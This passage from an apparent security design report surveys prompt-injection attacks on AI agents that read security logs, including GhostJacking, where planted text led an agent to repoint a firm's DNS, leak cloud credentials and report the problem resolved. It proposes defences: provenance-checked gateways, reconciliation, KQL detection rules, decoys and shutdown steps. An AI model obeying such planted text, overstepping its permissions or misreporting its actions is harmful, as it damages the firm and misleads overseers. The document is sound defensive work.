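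LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* shows that an attacker can put false details into a language model's summary of a log with little effort. A consultant at LevelBlue, a security services company, planted text in a web request, in the username of a remote login and in a failed Windows login, then had a different model summarise each log. All three summaries contained the false details that the text asked for. The Windows summary blamed a payroll computer that had nothing to do with the login. In a separate test, Windows recorded all 240 characters that the consultant put in the username and domain fields, so length was not an obstacle. The post reports only one demonstration of each attack, so it doesn't show how often they would work.

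In IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026), Jeff Brown adds phishing mailboxes, fraud alerts and support tickets to the places where outsiders can leave text for an agent. Some of that text may not reach the agent, since a SIEM can shorten or reformat what it stores. *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's poster for the 2026 DEF CON hacking conference, catalogues the attacker-written fields that survive ingestion into a working SIEM. The invented firm could do the same by putting a harmless marker in each field and checking which markers reach its agent.

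### How often planted text changes a verdict

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on synthetic logs. The model had to label each event, summarise it or recommend a response. They tried four kinds of planted text against four levels of defence, with 120 malicious logs in each combination.

Plain orders to ignore earlier instructions never got an attack labelled harmless, and neither did text made to look encoded. Text that claimed to come from someone in authority, such as a security administrator, was much more successful. So was text that imitated the formatting of the log or of an analyst's verdict, which the model treated as a conclusion. The table gives the share of malicious logs on which each kind succeeded.

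| Planted text and task | No defence | Prompt marks fields as untrusted | The same, plus a keyword filter | Untrusted marking, plus fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False authority, labelling | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| False formatting, labelling | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| False authority, summary | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| False formatting, summary | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| False authority, recommendation | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
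| False formatting, recommendation | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

The margin of error is seven to nine percentage points for the main results, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Summaries were clearly the weakest point. In most of the successful attacks on them, the model left the attack out of the summary or played it down, without ever calling the event harmless. A program that looked only for wrong labels would have missed nearly all of these.

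The rates may not hold for newer models. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst from earlier research. It predicted that direct orders would work 92% of the time in the undefended labelling test, but none worked on the real model. The researchers didn't test agents with tools, or attackers who could see a result and try again.

Whether an agent obeys an attacker's hidden instructions can depend as much on the team's own prompt as on the model. At Black Hat Asia 2026, Nakajima presented *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, which describes an agent that investigates computers through Velociraptor, an evidence-collection tool. He hid text in a scheduled task on a compromised Windows machine, telling the agent to report that it had found no threat. He ran 50 trials for each combination of four models and four prompts. When the prompt set out the steps and an exact format for the answer, three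 models never obeyed the text and the fourth obeyed it in 12% of trials. With the three looser prompts, Qwen3-235B obeyed in 98% to 100% of trials, while Gemini 2.5 Flash obeyed in 0% to 34%.

Pandey and Bhujang's results for fixed answers are less encouraging. When attacks used false authority, labelling was worse with fixed answers than with the untrusted marking alone. Nakajima's format also required a confidence score, reasons and a list of suspicious items, which may have kept the model focused on the evidence. A firm that adopts a strict format should ask for evidence as well as a label, and test the format with its own model.

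Nakajima also tried a narrower role, which stopped attacks that made the agent run commands on other machines, but not attacks that hid evidence or made a harmless task look suspicious. None of the four arrangements stops these last two kinds, because a credential limits what the agent can do, not what it concludes.

### False evidence without an instruction

An attacker can mislead the agent without giving it instructions. *AgentLSD* (2026), which tested AI security agents on hacking challenges that contained decoys, warns that a forged "resolved" event in a security log could make an agent close a case too early. A filter that looks for instructions would miss such an event. The paper cautions against generalizing its measured effects to real systems.

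In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) studied this in a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure, with 26 types of attack. A language model that triaged the alerts removed 90% of the false alarms it saw, but it also removed every alert for 31% to 44% of the attacks. That share rose when attackers wrote cover stories into the fields they controlled. For the laptop in accounts, a cover story might be a script name that matches a real maintenance job.

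Canale then had a fixed policy send the riskiest alerts straight to analysts before Gemini 4 saw the rest, so four-fifths of the detected attacks reached analysts whatever the model concluded. The model erased none of the 25 attacks left to it, and an attacker who adapted the cover stories erased none of the seven targeted. With so few targeted attacks, the true rate could be as high as about 40%, even if the seven were a random sample. In three new simulated environments, the model erased four attacks. The policy still looks like better protection than a warning in the prompt, and the invented firm could use it under any of the four arrangements.

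### When the agent can also act

If an agent has tools, text planted by an attacker can lead it to change the network. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested this with agents that read cloud logs and fix the errors they find. Each of eight models received 32 attack texts, and each text was tried five times. Llama 3.3 70B ran the planted command in 86.2% of its 160 trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. Telling the agents not to carry out fixes reduced the rate to zero for most models, but Llama still ran the command 30% of the time.

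Microsoft's commercial filter detected one of the 32 texts when they were in a log and Google's detected none, although both filters detected those texts outside a log.

Sonnet 4.6 did not repeat its perfect score against an attack that researchers from Tenet, an Israeli security start-up, presented at DEF CON on 9 August 2026. Callahan's *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34* reports that the talk's title began "Your WAF Blocked Us, That Was The Exploit". (A WAF is a firewall that filters requests to a website.) The attack, which the researchers call GhostJacking, starts with a request that Cloudflare's firewall blocks and logs word for word. When an analyst later asks an AI agent to review the event, the agent reads planted text that looks like the output of a security scanner that has found a fault in the company's DNS settings. The agent tries to fix the fault by pointing the company's domain at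 the attacker's server and then, according to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, reports the problem as resolved.

This worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which was running Sonnet 4.6 according to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*. Shah used a fixed set of texts and counted only commands that the model ran word for word, whereas Tenet made its text look like part of the agent's job. Tenet also showed in a separate lab test that one AI agent could refine an attack on another by learning from each refusal. A model that resists every text in a published test may therefore still obey one that an attacker has written specifically for it.

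PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* (2026) notes that Tenet ran all its demonstrations in a lab and that nobody has confirmed an attack on a real company. Tenet also found 48 organisations whose set-up might be vulnerable. In the Cloudflare demonstration, the agent had permission to read the logs and change the settings. With read access alone, it could only have passed on the false finding.

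In Tenet's attack through Sentry, a service that collects software errors, Sentry's own agent read a planted error report and presented the attacker's "fix" as its own finding. A second agent trusted the finding and ran the attacker's code. The invented firm's two-agent design avoids this only if the first agent can't pass on free text.

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) comes closest to the invented firm's case because its simulated agents could isolate computers. They could also block web domains and reset users' passwords. Barnes ran four models through 40 incidents each, all with planted text. Depending on the model, planted text that gave obvious orders influenced the agents' actions in 0% to 7% of cases, and planted text that fitted the incident did so in 15% to 25%. Barnes counted an action as influenced if it included something, such as a computer's name, that appeared only in the planted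 text.

Barnes's agents also took at least one wrong action in 45% of incidents with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most cautious model, and in 82.5% with GPT-5.2. Planted text may have caused some of these errors, but the agents also acted hastily. At most 54% of any model's actions came after the agent had fetched trusted evidence about the target. These models are no longer the newest, and the prompt listed every response tool with examples, which may have encouraged the agents to use them. Even so, the results support adding a check that stops a wrong isolation whatever its cause.

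### Checking where an argument came from

Nguyen moved from simulations to a deployed security system in which a language model read logs and a firewall carried out the model's decisions. In the attack he calls "actuator hijacking", the attacker has no access to the security team's tools and only has to trigger log entries on a monitored computer. Nguyen tested eight scenarios from four categories of attack. Three succeeded without a defence, and none succeeded with the full defence. One of the three made the system block the firm's own network gateway, the device that connects the firm to other networks.

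The defence restricts the arguments of each privileged action, meaning the details that say what to act on. Each one must come from a trusted field that a parser, an ordinary program that splits log entries into named parts, has labelled with its origin. The model's free text never counts as a source. At the invented firm, the check could work like this:

1. The parser splits the alert into fields and labels each one. It marks the device ID as trusted because Defender supplied it, and the command line as untrusted because anyone using the laptop could have written it.
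2. The agent asks to isolate a device and names the field that holds the device's ID.
3. The gateway reads that field from the SIEM itself, without using the agent's copy.
4. If the field has a trusted label and holds a valid device ID, the gateway goes on to its other checks. Otherwise it refuses.

If an attacker plants an instruction in the command line to isolate a domain controller, the agent may try to follow it, but the gateway refuses because the domain controller's ID isn't in any trusted field of that alert. The gateway described earlier already applies much of this rule when it compares the requested device with the one in the alert. If an alert concerns only one device, the agent could send just the alert number and have the gateway look up the rest, so the model couldn't supply the wrong device ID.

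Like the gateway's other checks, this one has to run outside the model. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) concludes that it isn't enough to show the model the labels and ask it to refuse untrusted requests. In a small test with the agent OpenClaw, a warning beside the untrusted text didn't stop one of the paper's attacks.

The labels also need protection. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) tested a system that hides dangerous tools from an agent until a specific field authorises their use. No planted instruction succeeded while that field was intact. When attackers could forge the field, they succeeded in 25% of 240 trials, the same rate as in a simpler system that didn't weigh each tool's risk. At the invented firm, neither the agent nor anyone who can write to a log should be able to change a label.

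Eight scenarios on one system, with one model, are enough to prove that the attack is possible outside a simulation, but too few to establish how often it works. If the eight were a random sample of attacks, three successes would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 76%, and no successes with a rate of up to 37%. Nguyen also chose the scenarios rather than sampling them at random.

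The rule's logic is the reason to expect it to work elsewhere. If the labels are right and every privileged action passes through the check, text in an untrusted field can't supply a target. A firm would still need to find out whether both conditions hold in its own system and how many legitimate isolations the rule would refuse.

### When a correct field names the wrong device

A parser can read a field correctly and still give the gateway the wrong target. Some kinds of network traffic let the sender forge the source address, so an alert may accurately record an address the attacker made up. Addresses can also be reassigned, so the one an infected laptop had at 2 a.m. may belong to a colleague's laptop by 3 a.m. If many employees connect through one VPN server, the log may show the server's address for all of them, and isolating the server would disconnect them all.

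The EDR's own device ID avoids most of these problems because it belongs to one installation of the software and doesn't depend on an address. But it doesn't help if the attacker wants a particular device offline. Someone with access to the finance director's laptop could run a well-known hacking tool on it an hour before a deadline. The alert would be real and the ID correct, so it would be reasonable for the agent to isolate the laptop, even though that is what the attacker wanted.

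The gateway therefore also has to take into account what the device does. Addington proposes a design, Agent-Lock, that checks each planned action against the firm's records of its equipment, accounts and approved changes. It also checks sequences of actions and refuses any that would cut off central monitoring or the login systems. The invented firm could extend that idea to ordinary devices. If only two laptops can release payments, isolating one does little harm, but isolating both on payday could leave staff unpaid. A critical device list that covers each laptop separately would miss this.

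### What rotation and short tokens can stop

Neither rotation nor short token life hinders a hijacked agent, and each helps against only some kinds of theft.

| What the attacker has | Rotation | Short token life |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the agent's secret | Helps once the firm revokes the old secret | Doesn't help, because the thief can request new tokens |
| A copy of an access token | Doesn't help, because the token usually works until it expires | Helps, but minutes may be enough if the token covers every device |
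| Control of the agent's server | Doesn't help, because the attacker can use the new secret | Doesn't help, because the attacker can request new tokens |
| Planted text that the agent obeys | Doesn't help, because the agent uses the new secret | Doesn't help, because the agent requests a token for the case |

Expiring authority is especially weak against text an attacker plants, because the text reaches the agent inside an alert, just when the agent may ask for permission to isolate an endpoint.

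An attacker who hijacks the agent can also steal credentials. In Tenet's attack through Datadog, a monitoring service, a planted alert made Claude Code run a command that sent cloud credentials to the attacker. After a hijacking, the firm should replace every secret that the agent could read. That may not be enough, because attackers can also leave backdoors in the agent's configuration, memory and tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026). Planted text has fewer places to persist if the agent starts each alert with an empty memory and can't edit its own configuration.

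Planted text can include the attacker's credential. Tenet found that when a document contained a hidden token from the attacker's environment, Claude Desktop's network filter accepted the token and let data out. Anthropic fixed the flaw before the talk. The invented firm's gateway guards against this because it also requires proof that the caller holds the agent's private key.

### The four arrangements compared

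Under all four arrangements, an attacker can misuse the agent's access to five log tables and its permission to close alerts. The five-table limit keeps the attacker from reading some more detailed data. TrustedSec's *waf fu or some log replay nonsense* explains that firewall logs can contain enough of a user's request for someone to resend it, including cookies and other login data unless the firm redacts them.

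If the agent can only recommend isolating a device, an attacker who hijacks it must also persuade an analyst to act. If the agent has a permanent role that lets it isolate devices itself, the attacker could take all 150 critical devices offline in under 13 minutes, assuming each command takes five seconds.

With expiring authority, the issuer's checks can protect the domain controllers. But the firm gets 2,000 alerts a day, so without a limit on the number of tokens, a hijacked agent might still isolate hundreds of laptops. The gateway's budget prevents that. A limit on an action applies whether a legitimate request or planted text prompted it, as *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) points out about a rule on sending data.

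An agent that only recommends actions gives an attacker the least, and suits a firm with analysts on duty at all hours. If the firm needs the agent to isolate endpoints at night, the gateway offers the best protection against a hijacked agent, provided the firm secures the gateway's own credential. A permanent role offers the least protection against both threats, though the dedicated user account described earlier would still protect the critical devices.

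The table shows the worst outcome for isolation at the invented firm, assuming that the permanent role and the gateway's credential cover every device.

| Arrangement | Hijacked agent | Stolen credential |
|---|---|---|
| Only recommends | An analyst approves isolating a domain controller | No isolations |
| Permanent narrow role | All 150 critical devices offline in under 13 minutes, then ordinary ones | All 150 critical devices within two minutes and all 6,000 endpoints within hours; the thief can also reconnect a compromised laptop |
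| Authority that expires, with a token for one device | Possibly hundreds of ordinary laptops a day, if the issuer checks alerts but doesn't count tokens | One device with a stolen token; with the agent's key, the same as a hijacked agent |
| Authority that expires, with a five-minute token for any device | The same as a permanent role if the issuer grants every request | About 250 devices on average with a stolen token; with the agent's key, the same as a hijacked agent |
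| Gateway | Five ordinary laptops an hour and 20 a day, all with open alerts; more if an analyst approves them | With the agent's credential, the same as a hijacked agent; with the gateway's, the same as a stolen permanent role |

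## Detecting misuse and cutting the agent off

None of the four arrangements stops every attack, so the hypothetical firm also has to detect misuse and stop it. Someone using a stolen credential usually works from a different place or in a different way than the agent, so the firm can look for calls that don't fit the agent's normal pattern. But a hijacked agent sends its calls from the right server with the right token, so the firm has to check whether each action had a valid reason.

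### Signs of a stolen credential

A stolen secret and a stolen token show up in different logs. A thief with the agent's secret has to request a token from Entra, which records the request, but a thief with a copied token doesn't need to contact Entra. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), from the German security company ERNW, explains that the service receiving the token checks its signature and expiry time itself. Only that service's log can show where the thief's calls come from, so a firm that watches only Entra's sign-in logs will miss a stolen token.

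| Sign | Where to look | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| New network address or region | Entra's sign-in logs for a stolen secret; the SIEM's or EDR's logs for a stolen token | An engineer moved the agent to another server |
| New client, such as a different programming library | The same logs | A software update |
| One token in use at two addresses | Logs of the service that accepts the token | The agent's traffic leaves through two internet connections |
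| Refused calls outside the role | The SIEM's or EDR's logs | The model tried a table it can't read |
| Use while the agent is idle | Those logs, compared with the agent's or gateway's own record | An engineer is running a test |

A new region is a weak sign of credential theft because a thief can rent a server in the agent's region. A new IP address is a much stronger sign if the agent always uses the same one, but then the firm should block other addresses where the product allows it.

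The last two signs are far more useful for the isolation credential than for the reading one. The agent makes a call about every four seconds, so its reading credential is rarely idle, and a model that writes its own searches will sometimes try a table outside its role and be refused. The isolation credential makes only one kind of call, about 12 times a day, so a refused call or a token request when no isolation is under way deserves an analyst's immediate attention.

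### What to log

| System | Table or log | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Entra | `AADServicePrincipalSignInLogs` for applications; `AADNonInteractiveUserSignInLogs` for user accounts | Time, identity, ID of the secret or certificate, address, region, target service, result |
| Entra | `AuditLogs` | Who changed which identity, old and new values, `agentType`, `blueprintId` |
| Defender | `CloudAppEvents` | Action, device, comment, account, client address |
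| Defender | Machine action records | `requestor`, `requestSource`, `externalID`, `status`, `cancellationRequestor` |
| CrowdStrike | Audit log for API clients in the Falcon console | API client, change, person, time |
| Sentinel | `LAQueryLogs` | Identity, query text, result code, number of rows returned |
| Gateway | A table the firm creates | Alert and its status, device, decision, approver, policy version |

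The logs should contain the ID of each secret, but never the secret or token itself.

In Entra's audit log, an agent's creation looks like any other application's. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* explains that an `agentType` value other than `notAgentic` means an agent was involved. Microsoft also says an agent's sign-ins can appear in any of the four sign-in logs, depending on how it signs in, so a rule that reads only one log may miss some.

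CrowdStrike (2019) mentions the audit log for API clients but doesn't name its events, and the console may have changed since. A firm that uses Falcon should contain and release a spare laptop, then note which events appear and where.

The hypothetical firm should run the same test in Defender. Microsoft lists device isolation as an audited activity, but auditing must be turned on in Purview, its compliance service. Microsoft also says that `CloudAppEvents` receives data only if the firm has connected Microsoft 365 to Defender for Cloud Apps. In the forum post *Defender XDR Unified Audit Logs*, a customer (ghjneam1, 2025) reported seeing past isolations in Defender's Action center but finding none in the audit search. One post doesn't show that this problem is common, but if a firm had it, detection rules that rely on those audit records would never fire.

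Agents' activity may also appear in logs less than expected. *Operational Notes on Microsoft Security Copilot Agents in Defender XDR*, a community post, reports activity in `CloudAppEvents` from only two of Microsoft's security agents, one of which was the triage agent. The Threat Hunting Agent ran searches without any visible activity under its own identity.

### Matching each isolation to a reason

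Reconciliation means comparing two independent records of the same events, as an accountant compares a company's books with its bank statement. At the invented firm, Defender records each device isolation, and the gateway records which isolations it approved and why. Every isolation should match an open alert on the same device and a recorded decision.

If the agent has a permanent role and no gateway, reconciliation can catch a hijacking in which planted text directs the agent to isolate a device that isn't in the alert. A gateway rejects such a request before it reaches Defender, so an isolation with no matching decision means that someone bypassed the gateway, perhaps with its stolen credential. The thief's calls would appear under the gateway's name in Defender's log, but the gateway would have no record of them.

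Something other than the agent has to decide whether to cut it off. A hijacked agent can write a convincing reason for its actions in its own log, so the firm should keep that explanation for investigators but not count it as evidence that the actions were legitimate.

Some products offer a field for linking the two records. Microsoft describes `externalID` as an ID that customers can submit with an action for their own matching. Its page for the isolation command doesn't list this field, so an engineer should test whether the command accepts it. Elastic's *Cancel a response action* describes a request with fields for alert and case numbers, and Elastic logs the action in any cases connected to those alerts. These links save work but don't prove that an action was legitimate, because a credential thief can enter a real alert number for the wrong device.

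Reconciliation also misses an attacker who triggers a genuine alert on the device they want offline, and it doesn't show whether the agent was right to close an alert. To check closures, the firm can run a query whenever analysts confirm an attack on a device, listing every alert the agent closed on that device in the previous 30 days. If one of those alerts flagged the start of the attack, the analysts can check whether planted text or a simple mistake led the agent to close it.

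### Three detection rules

The rules below use KQL, Microsoft's query language, and run in Sentinel. The first two adapt KQL Search's *List Device Isolations* and *Device Removed From Isolation* queries. The firm creates the two tables whose names end in `_CL`, one for the gateway's decisions and one for analysts' cases.

The first rule finds isolations without an alert and a decision. It needs at least 28 hours of data, because the alert may be a day older than the isolation.

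```
let Isolations = CloudAppEvents
    | where TimeGenerated > ago(3h) and ActionType == "IsolateDevice"
    | project ReportId, IsolatedAt = TimeGenerated, AccountDisplayName,
        Device = tolower(tostring(parse_json(RawEventData).DeviceName));
let Decisions = GatewayLog_CL
    | where Action == "isolate" and AlertStatus == "open"
    | project AlertId, DecidedAt = TimeGenerated, Device = tolower(DeviceName);
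let Alerts = AlertEvidence
    | project AlertId, AlertedAt = TimeGenerated, Device = tolower(DeviceName);
let Matched = Isolations
    | join kind=inner Decisions on Device
    | join kind=inner Alerts on AlertId, Device
    | where DecidedAt between ((IsolatedAt - 5m) .. (IsolatedAt + 1m))
    | where AlertedAt between ((DecidedAt - 24h) .. DecidedAt)
    | distinct ReportId;
Isolations | where ReportId !in (Matched)
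```

Analysts' isolations and Defender's automatic ones will also trigger this rule. The firm can match the analysts' isolations to cases, and exclude the automatic ones after checking how they appear in past records. It shouldn't limit the rule to the agent's account, because a thief might use a different account.

The second rule finds releases that no analyst approved in a case. An attacker who reconnects a compromised laptop would trigger it.

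```
let Releases = CloudAppEvents
    | where TimeGenerated > ago(3h) and ActionType == "ReleaseFromIsolation"
    | project ReportId, ReleasedAt = TimeGenerated, AccountDisplayName,
        Device = tolower(tostring(parse_json(RawEventData).DeviceName));
let Cases = CaseLog_CL
    | where Decision == "release"
    | project CaseId, ApprovedAt = TimeGenerated, Device = tolower(DeviceName);
let Matched = Releases
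    | join kind=inner Cases on Device
    | where ApprovedAt between ((ReleasedAt - 1h) .. ReleasedAt)
    | distinct ReportId;
Releases | where ReportId !in (Matched)
```

The third rule detects secrets, permissions and owners added to important identities. An attacker may add a second secret to keep access after the firm replaces the first.

```
let Watched = dynamic(["agent-id", "gateway-id", "blueprint-id"]);
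AuditLogs
| where TimeGenerated > ago(3h)
| where OperationName has_any ("Update application",
    "Add service principal credentials", "Add app role assignment",
    "Add delegated permission grant", "Add owner")
| where tostring(TargetResources) has_any (Watched)
| project TimeGenerated, OperationName, InitiatedBy, TargetResources
```

The list has to include the blueprint, because an agent identity has no credentials of its own. An engineer should add and remove a test secret, permission and owner to confirm the operation names. Scheduled credential rotation will trigger the rule a few times a year, and the reviewer can match those alerts to a change ticket. Azure's activity log records changes to the agent's role in the Sentinel workspace, and Purview records changes to Defender's roles, so both need similar rules.

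All three rules depend on how quickly records arrive. If the audit record of an isolation takes an hour to reach Sentinel, a thief could isolate 1,500 devices before the first alert. A small program can read Defender's machine action records directly every minute and call an analyst as soon as it counts more than five isolations in an hour. The gateway has the same limit, but the program also counts isolations that never went through the gateway.

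### Logs and alerts out of the agent's reach

Sentinel would normally send the alerts from these rules to the triage agent, which has permission to close them. A hijacked agent could then close alerts about itself as false alarms. The firm should send any alert about the agent, the gateway or their credentials straight to an analyst's phone or a separate ticket queue.

All the logs need the same protection as the gateway's. The program that sends the gateway's logs to storage can only add records there. The firm can also set a retention period during which nobody, including an administrator, can change or delete a record.

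Someone who takes over that program can still stop sending records or send false ones. Numbering the records makes gaps visible, and an alert after ten minutes without records catches a complete stop. Each record can also contain a hash of the one before it, so changing an old record would break the chain. Someone who controls the program could rebuild the whole chain, so the firm should save the latest hash somewhere else every day.

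Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) announces a preview of 90 days of built-in storage for Defender data. That is probably too little history to investigate a slow theft. In the Drift case, attackers got into Salesloft's GitHub account in March and used the stolen tokens in August. The firm should keep records of its agent's sign-ins, permission changes and isolations for at least a year. These records take up little space compared with the logs the agent reads.

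### Decoy credentials and decoy devices

A decoy credential has no legitimate use, so almost any use of it is a sign of trouble. To make one, an engineer registers an application with no permissions in Entra, creates a secret for it, and saves the secret on the agent's server in a file with a name like `isolation-backup`. A thief who tries the secret gets a token that can't do anything, and the attempt appears in Entra's sign-in log. The alert rule only has to match the decoy's application ID.

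The agent itself might find the decoy and try it, as the coding agent at PocketOS did with a forgotten token. The firm would then learn that its agent looks for credentials outside its task, not that someone had stolen one. Automatic tools that search servers for exposed secrets may also set off the alert, so their owners need to know about it.

A second decoy secret, placed in a log entry that the agent can read, helps detect a different leak. If the secret is used, a person or program has taken it from the logs, perhaps through the agent's reports or its requests to outside services.

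A decoy device is a spare virtual machine that runs the EDR and has a tempting name, such as that of a domain controller, but has no users or workload. The agent has no reason to isolate a decoy unless the decoy raises an alert. Suppose a firm has 150 critical devices and adds ten decoys that look like them. A thief who picks targets at random from all 160 has about a 49% chance of hitting a decoy within the first ten commands.

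At Microsoft's maximum rate, ten commands take six seconds, so an analyst responding to an alert would act too late to protect the remaining devices. The alert should automatically trigger the first step of the shutdown. Decoys don't help against a thief who knows which devices are real or who wants to isolate only one laptop. The firm should keep the list of decoys out of any inventory the agent can read, and the gateway should treat decoys as critical devices and block commands to isolate them.

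### What behavioural baselines can add

Several vendors sell software that learns how an agent normally behaves and flags unusual behaviour. According to the trade publication DQ Channels, CrowdStrike's Agent Insider Threat Detection learns the normal behaviour of both the agent and its owner, can flag unusual activity that breaks no written rule, and lets analysts pause or stop a running agent. Help Net Security's *Exabeam brings AI-assisted security investigations to data that must stay on-premises* describes a product that puts an agent's prompts, tool calls and actions on one timeline and looks for changes in its behaviour.

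Baez explains how Splunk could combine weak signals into a risk score for an agent. The score would rise when the agent uses a tool for the first time, requests broader permissions, or sends data to a new destination. An analyst would get one alert when the total passes a threshold, instead of a separate alert for each event. He describes this as a conceptual extension of how Splunk already scores users and devices.

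None of the three accounts reports how many attacks the software caught or how many false alarms it raised. Exabeam says its AI triaged an average case in about ten minutes, compared with five hours for an analyst, but that comparison comes from its own security team and measures investigation speed, not detection accuracy. The case for baselines is plausible, but there is little public evidence on how well they work for agents like this one.

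Tools that learn an agent's normal behavior and flag departures from it seem most promising for the reading credential, because a thief who copies whole tables would look quite different from an agent that searches for one laptop at a time. But if a hijacked agent isolated one wrong laptop, that would look much like its 12 other isolations that day. A new model can also change how the agent searches. If an attacker is already active while the software is learning, it may accept the attacker's activity as normal.

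Before paying for such a product, the firm could run it for a month and count the alarms. During that month, an engineer could use the agent's credential from another server to copy a table and see whether the product raises an alarm.

### Why a small false-alarm rate is still too high

Even a detector that wrongly flags only 0.1% of normal calls would raise many false alarms. The invented firm's agent makes 20,000 calls a day, so the detector would raise 20 false alarms a day, or 7,300 a year. If one call a year is real misuse and the detector catches it, one in 7,301 alarms would be real.

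At five minutes per alarm, analysts would spend over 600 hours a year to find that one call, and they would probably start dismissing the alarms long before it came.

If the firm applies the same detector only to isolations, which number about 4,380 a year, a 0.1% error rate produces four or five false alarms a year. An analyst can investigate each one properly. This is also why exact rules and decoys are more useful here than a general search for odd behaviour.

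Requiring two signals also reduces false alarms. If each signal is wrong 0.1% of the time and the errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same call about seven times a year at 20,000 calls a day. In practice the errors often aren't independent, because an engineer who moves the agent to a new server may change its address and its client software at the same time. Requiring both signals would also miss an attack that shows only one.

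A thief who copies logs makes many calls, which makes the theft easier to detect. The detector normally raises fewer than one false alarm an hour. If a thief makes 1,000 calls in an hour and the detector flags only a tenth of them, it will raise 100 alarms, so the firm could detect the theft by setting an alert on the hourly count.

### Shutting the agent down

Once the firm suspects misuse, it should work through these steps in order:

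1. **Disable the identity.** An administrator disables the isolation identity in Entra, which then refuses to issue new tokens for it. An engineer also stops the gateway from sending commands. If the thief has the blueprint's credential, the administrator has to disable the blueprint, which may affect other agents.
2. **Revoke tokens.** For an application, the administrator marks it as compromised in Entra. For a user account, the administrator revokes its sign-in sessions. Neither is certain to stop a token that the thief already holds.
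3. **Rotate secrets.** The engineer replaces the identity's secrets and any others the attacker could have reached, and removes secrets, permissions and owners that the third detection rule shows the attacker added.
4. **Stop queued actions.** An analyst cancels isolations that haven't reached their devices yet.
5. **Review and release isolated devices.** Analysts compare each isolation with its alert, release the devices that had none, and look for compromised devices that the attacker released.

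If only the isolation credential is at risk, triage can keep running. If an attacker may control the agent, the firm should disable both of the agent's identities and have analysts handle the most serious alerts. An engineer should save the alerts the agent read and the model's output before restarting the agent. Otherwise, nobody may be able to find any text the attacker planted.

Entra can also block every agent in the firm with a Conditional Access policy, a rule about when Entra issues tokens. Microsoft recommends starting such policies in report-only mode, which records what they would block without blocking it. The firm should therefore create and test the policy in advance, and the person on call should know how to switch it from reporting to blocking.

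The fourth step matters because an isolation can stay pending for up to three days. Microsoft provides a command that cancels an action before it finishes, with the same rate limits as isolation. That command also needs a permission such as Machine.Isolate, and the firm has just disabled the identity that had it. An analyst can run the command with a delegated permission under their own sign-in, so the firm doesn't need a spare isolation credential for emergencies.

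For the fifth step, the `MitigationStatus` field in Defender's `DeviceInfo` table shows which devices are isolated, according to a Microsoft employee's reply in *MDATP KQL Query isolated machines*. Analysts can also undo an isolation from the Action center's history. That works well for ten devices, but releasing 1,500 requires a program.

After a hijacking, the analysts also need to recheck the alerts the agent closed. If planted text influenced the agent for three days, it may have closed 5,400 alerts. Rechecking them at five minutes each would take 450 hours, so the analysts should start with alerts on critical devices and alerts containing the planted text.

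### How long issued tokens keep working

Disabling an identity stops it from getting new tokens, but those already issued may still work. Entra offers no way to revoke a single access token. ERNW explains that revoking a user's sessions affects only refresh tokens, so an ordinary access token may keep working for up to 90 minutes afterward.

Continuous access evaluation (CAE) shortens this delay for some services. Entra notifies a service of events such as a disabled account, and the service then rejects the affected tokens even if they haven't expired. Microsoft says this takes up to 15 minutes. For applications, Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* lists three triggers: someone disables the application, someone deletes it, or Entra rates it as high-risk. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) shows how administrators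 can set the high-risk rating themselves with the command `Confirm-MgRiskyServicePrincipalCompromised`.

However, CAE for applications covers only requests to Microsoft Graph and doesn't support managed identities, which Azure creates and manages for programs. The isolation command goes to Defender's own API, so the firm should assume that a stolen token with the Machine.Isolate permission works until it expires.

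| Token | How long it may keep working after the firm disables the identity |
|---|---|
| Entra application token for Defender's isolation command | Until it expires, usually 60 to 90 minutes after issue |
| Entra application token for Microsoft Graph, with CAE | Up to about 15 minutes |
| Entra user token for a service with CAE | From a few seconds to about five minutes in ERNW's tests |
| CrowdStrike token | Until it expires, 30 minutes after issue, unless the firm has a copy to revoke |

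CrowdStrike's *OAuth2* describes a command for revoking a token early, but the request has to include the token itself. The firm can therefore revoke tokens that its own programs hold, but not one that a thief requested with a stolen secret, because it has no copy of that token. CrowdStrike's *Operations by Collection* lists commands for resetting an API client's secret and deleting the client. These should prevent new tokens from being issued, but the firm needs to test whether they also stop existing ones from working.

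Such a delay could let a thief take half the invented firm's devices offline, even if an analyst responds quickly. Suppose the thief gets a 90-minute token that can isolate any device and immediately starts using it at Microsoft's maximum rate. An analyst notices and disables the identity after 15 minutes, but the thief has already sent 1,500 commands. The token still works when the hourly allowance resets, so the thief sends another 1,500. A 60-minute token would probably limit the thief to the first 1,500.

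If the gateway uses the dedicated user account described earlier, the administrator might be able to stop a thief's token from working by removing that account's access to the device group. ERNW notes that removing a role or group isn't among the events that trigger CAE, but Defender may check the account's device access on every call, which the firm can confirm only by testing.

### Weaknesses in continuous access evaluation

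CAE protects a token only if the program requesting it asks for that protection, so someone who has stolen the agent's secret can request an ordinary token instead. CAE is therefore useful against a copied token but much less useful against a stolen secret.

Few services support Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE), even for users. ERNW requested tokens for Microsoft's own services and was able to inspect the tokens for 740 of them. Only 33 of those 740 services supported CAE. Intune showed no sign of support, and neither did Azure Key Vault, where many firms store their secrets.

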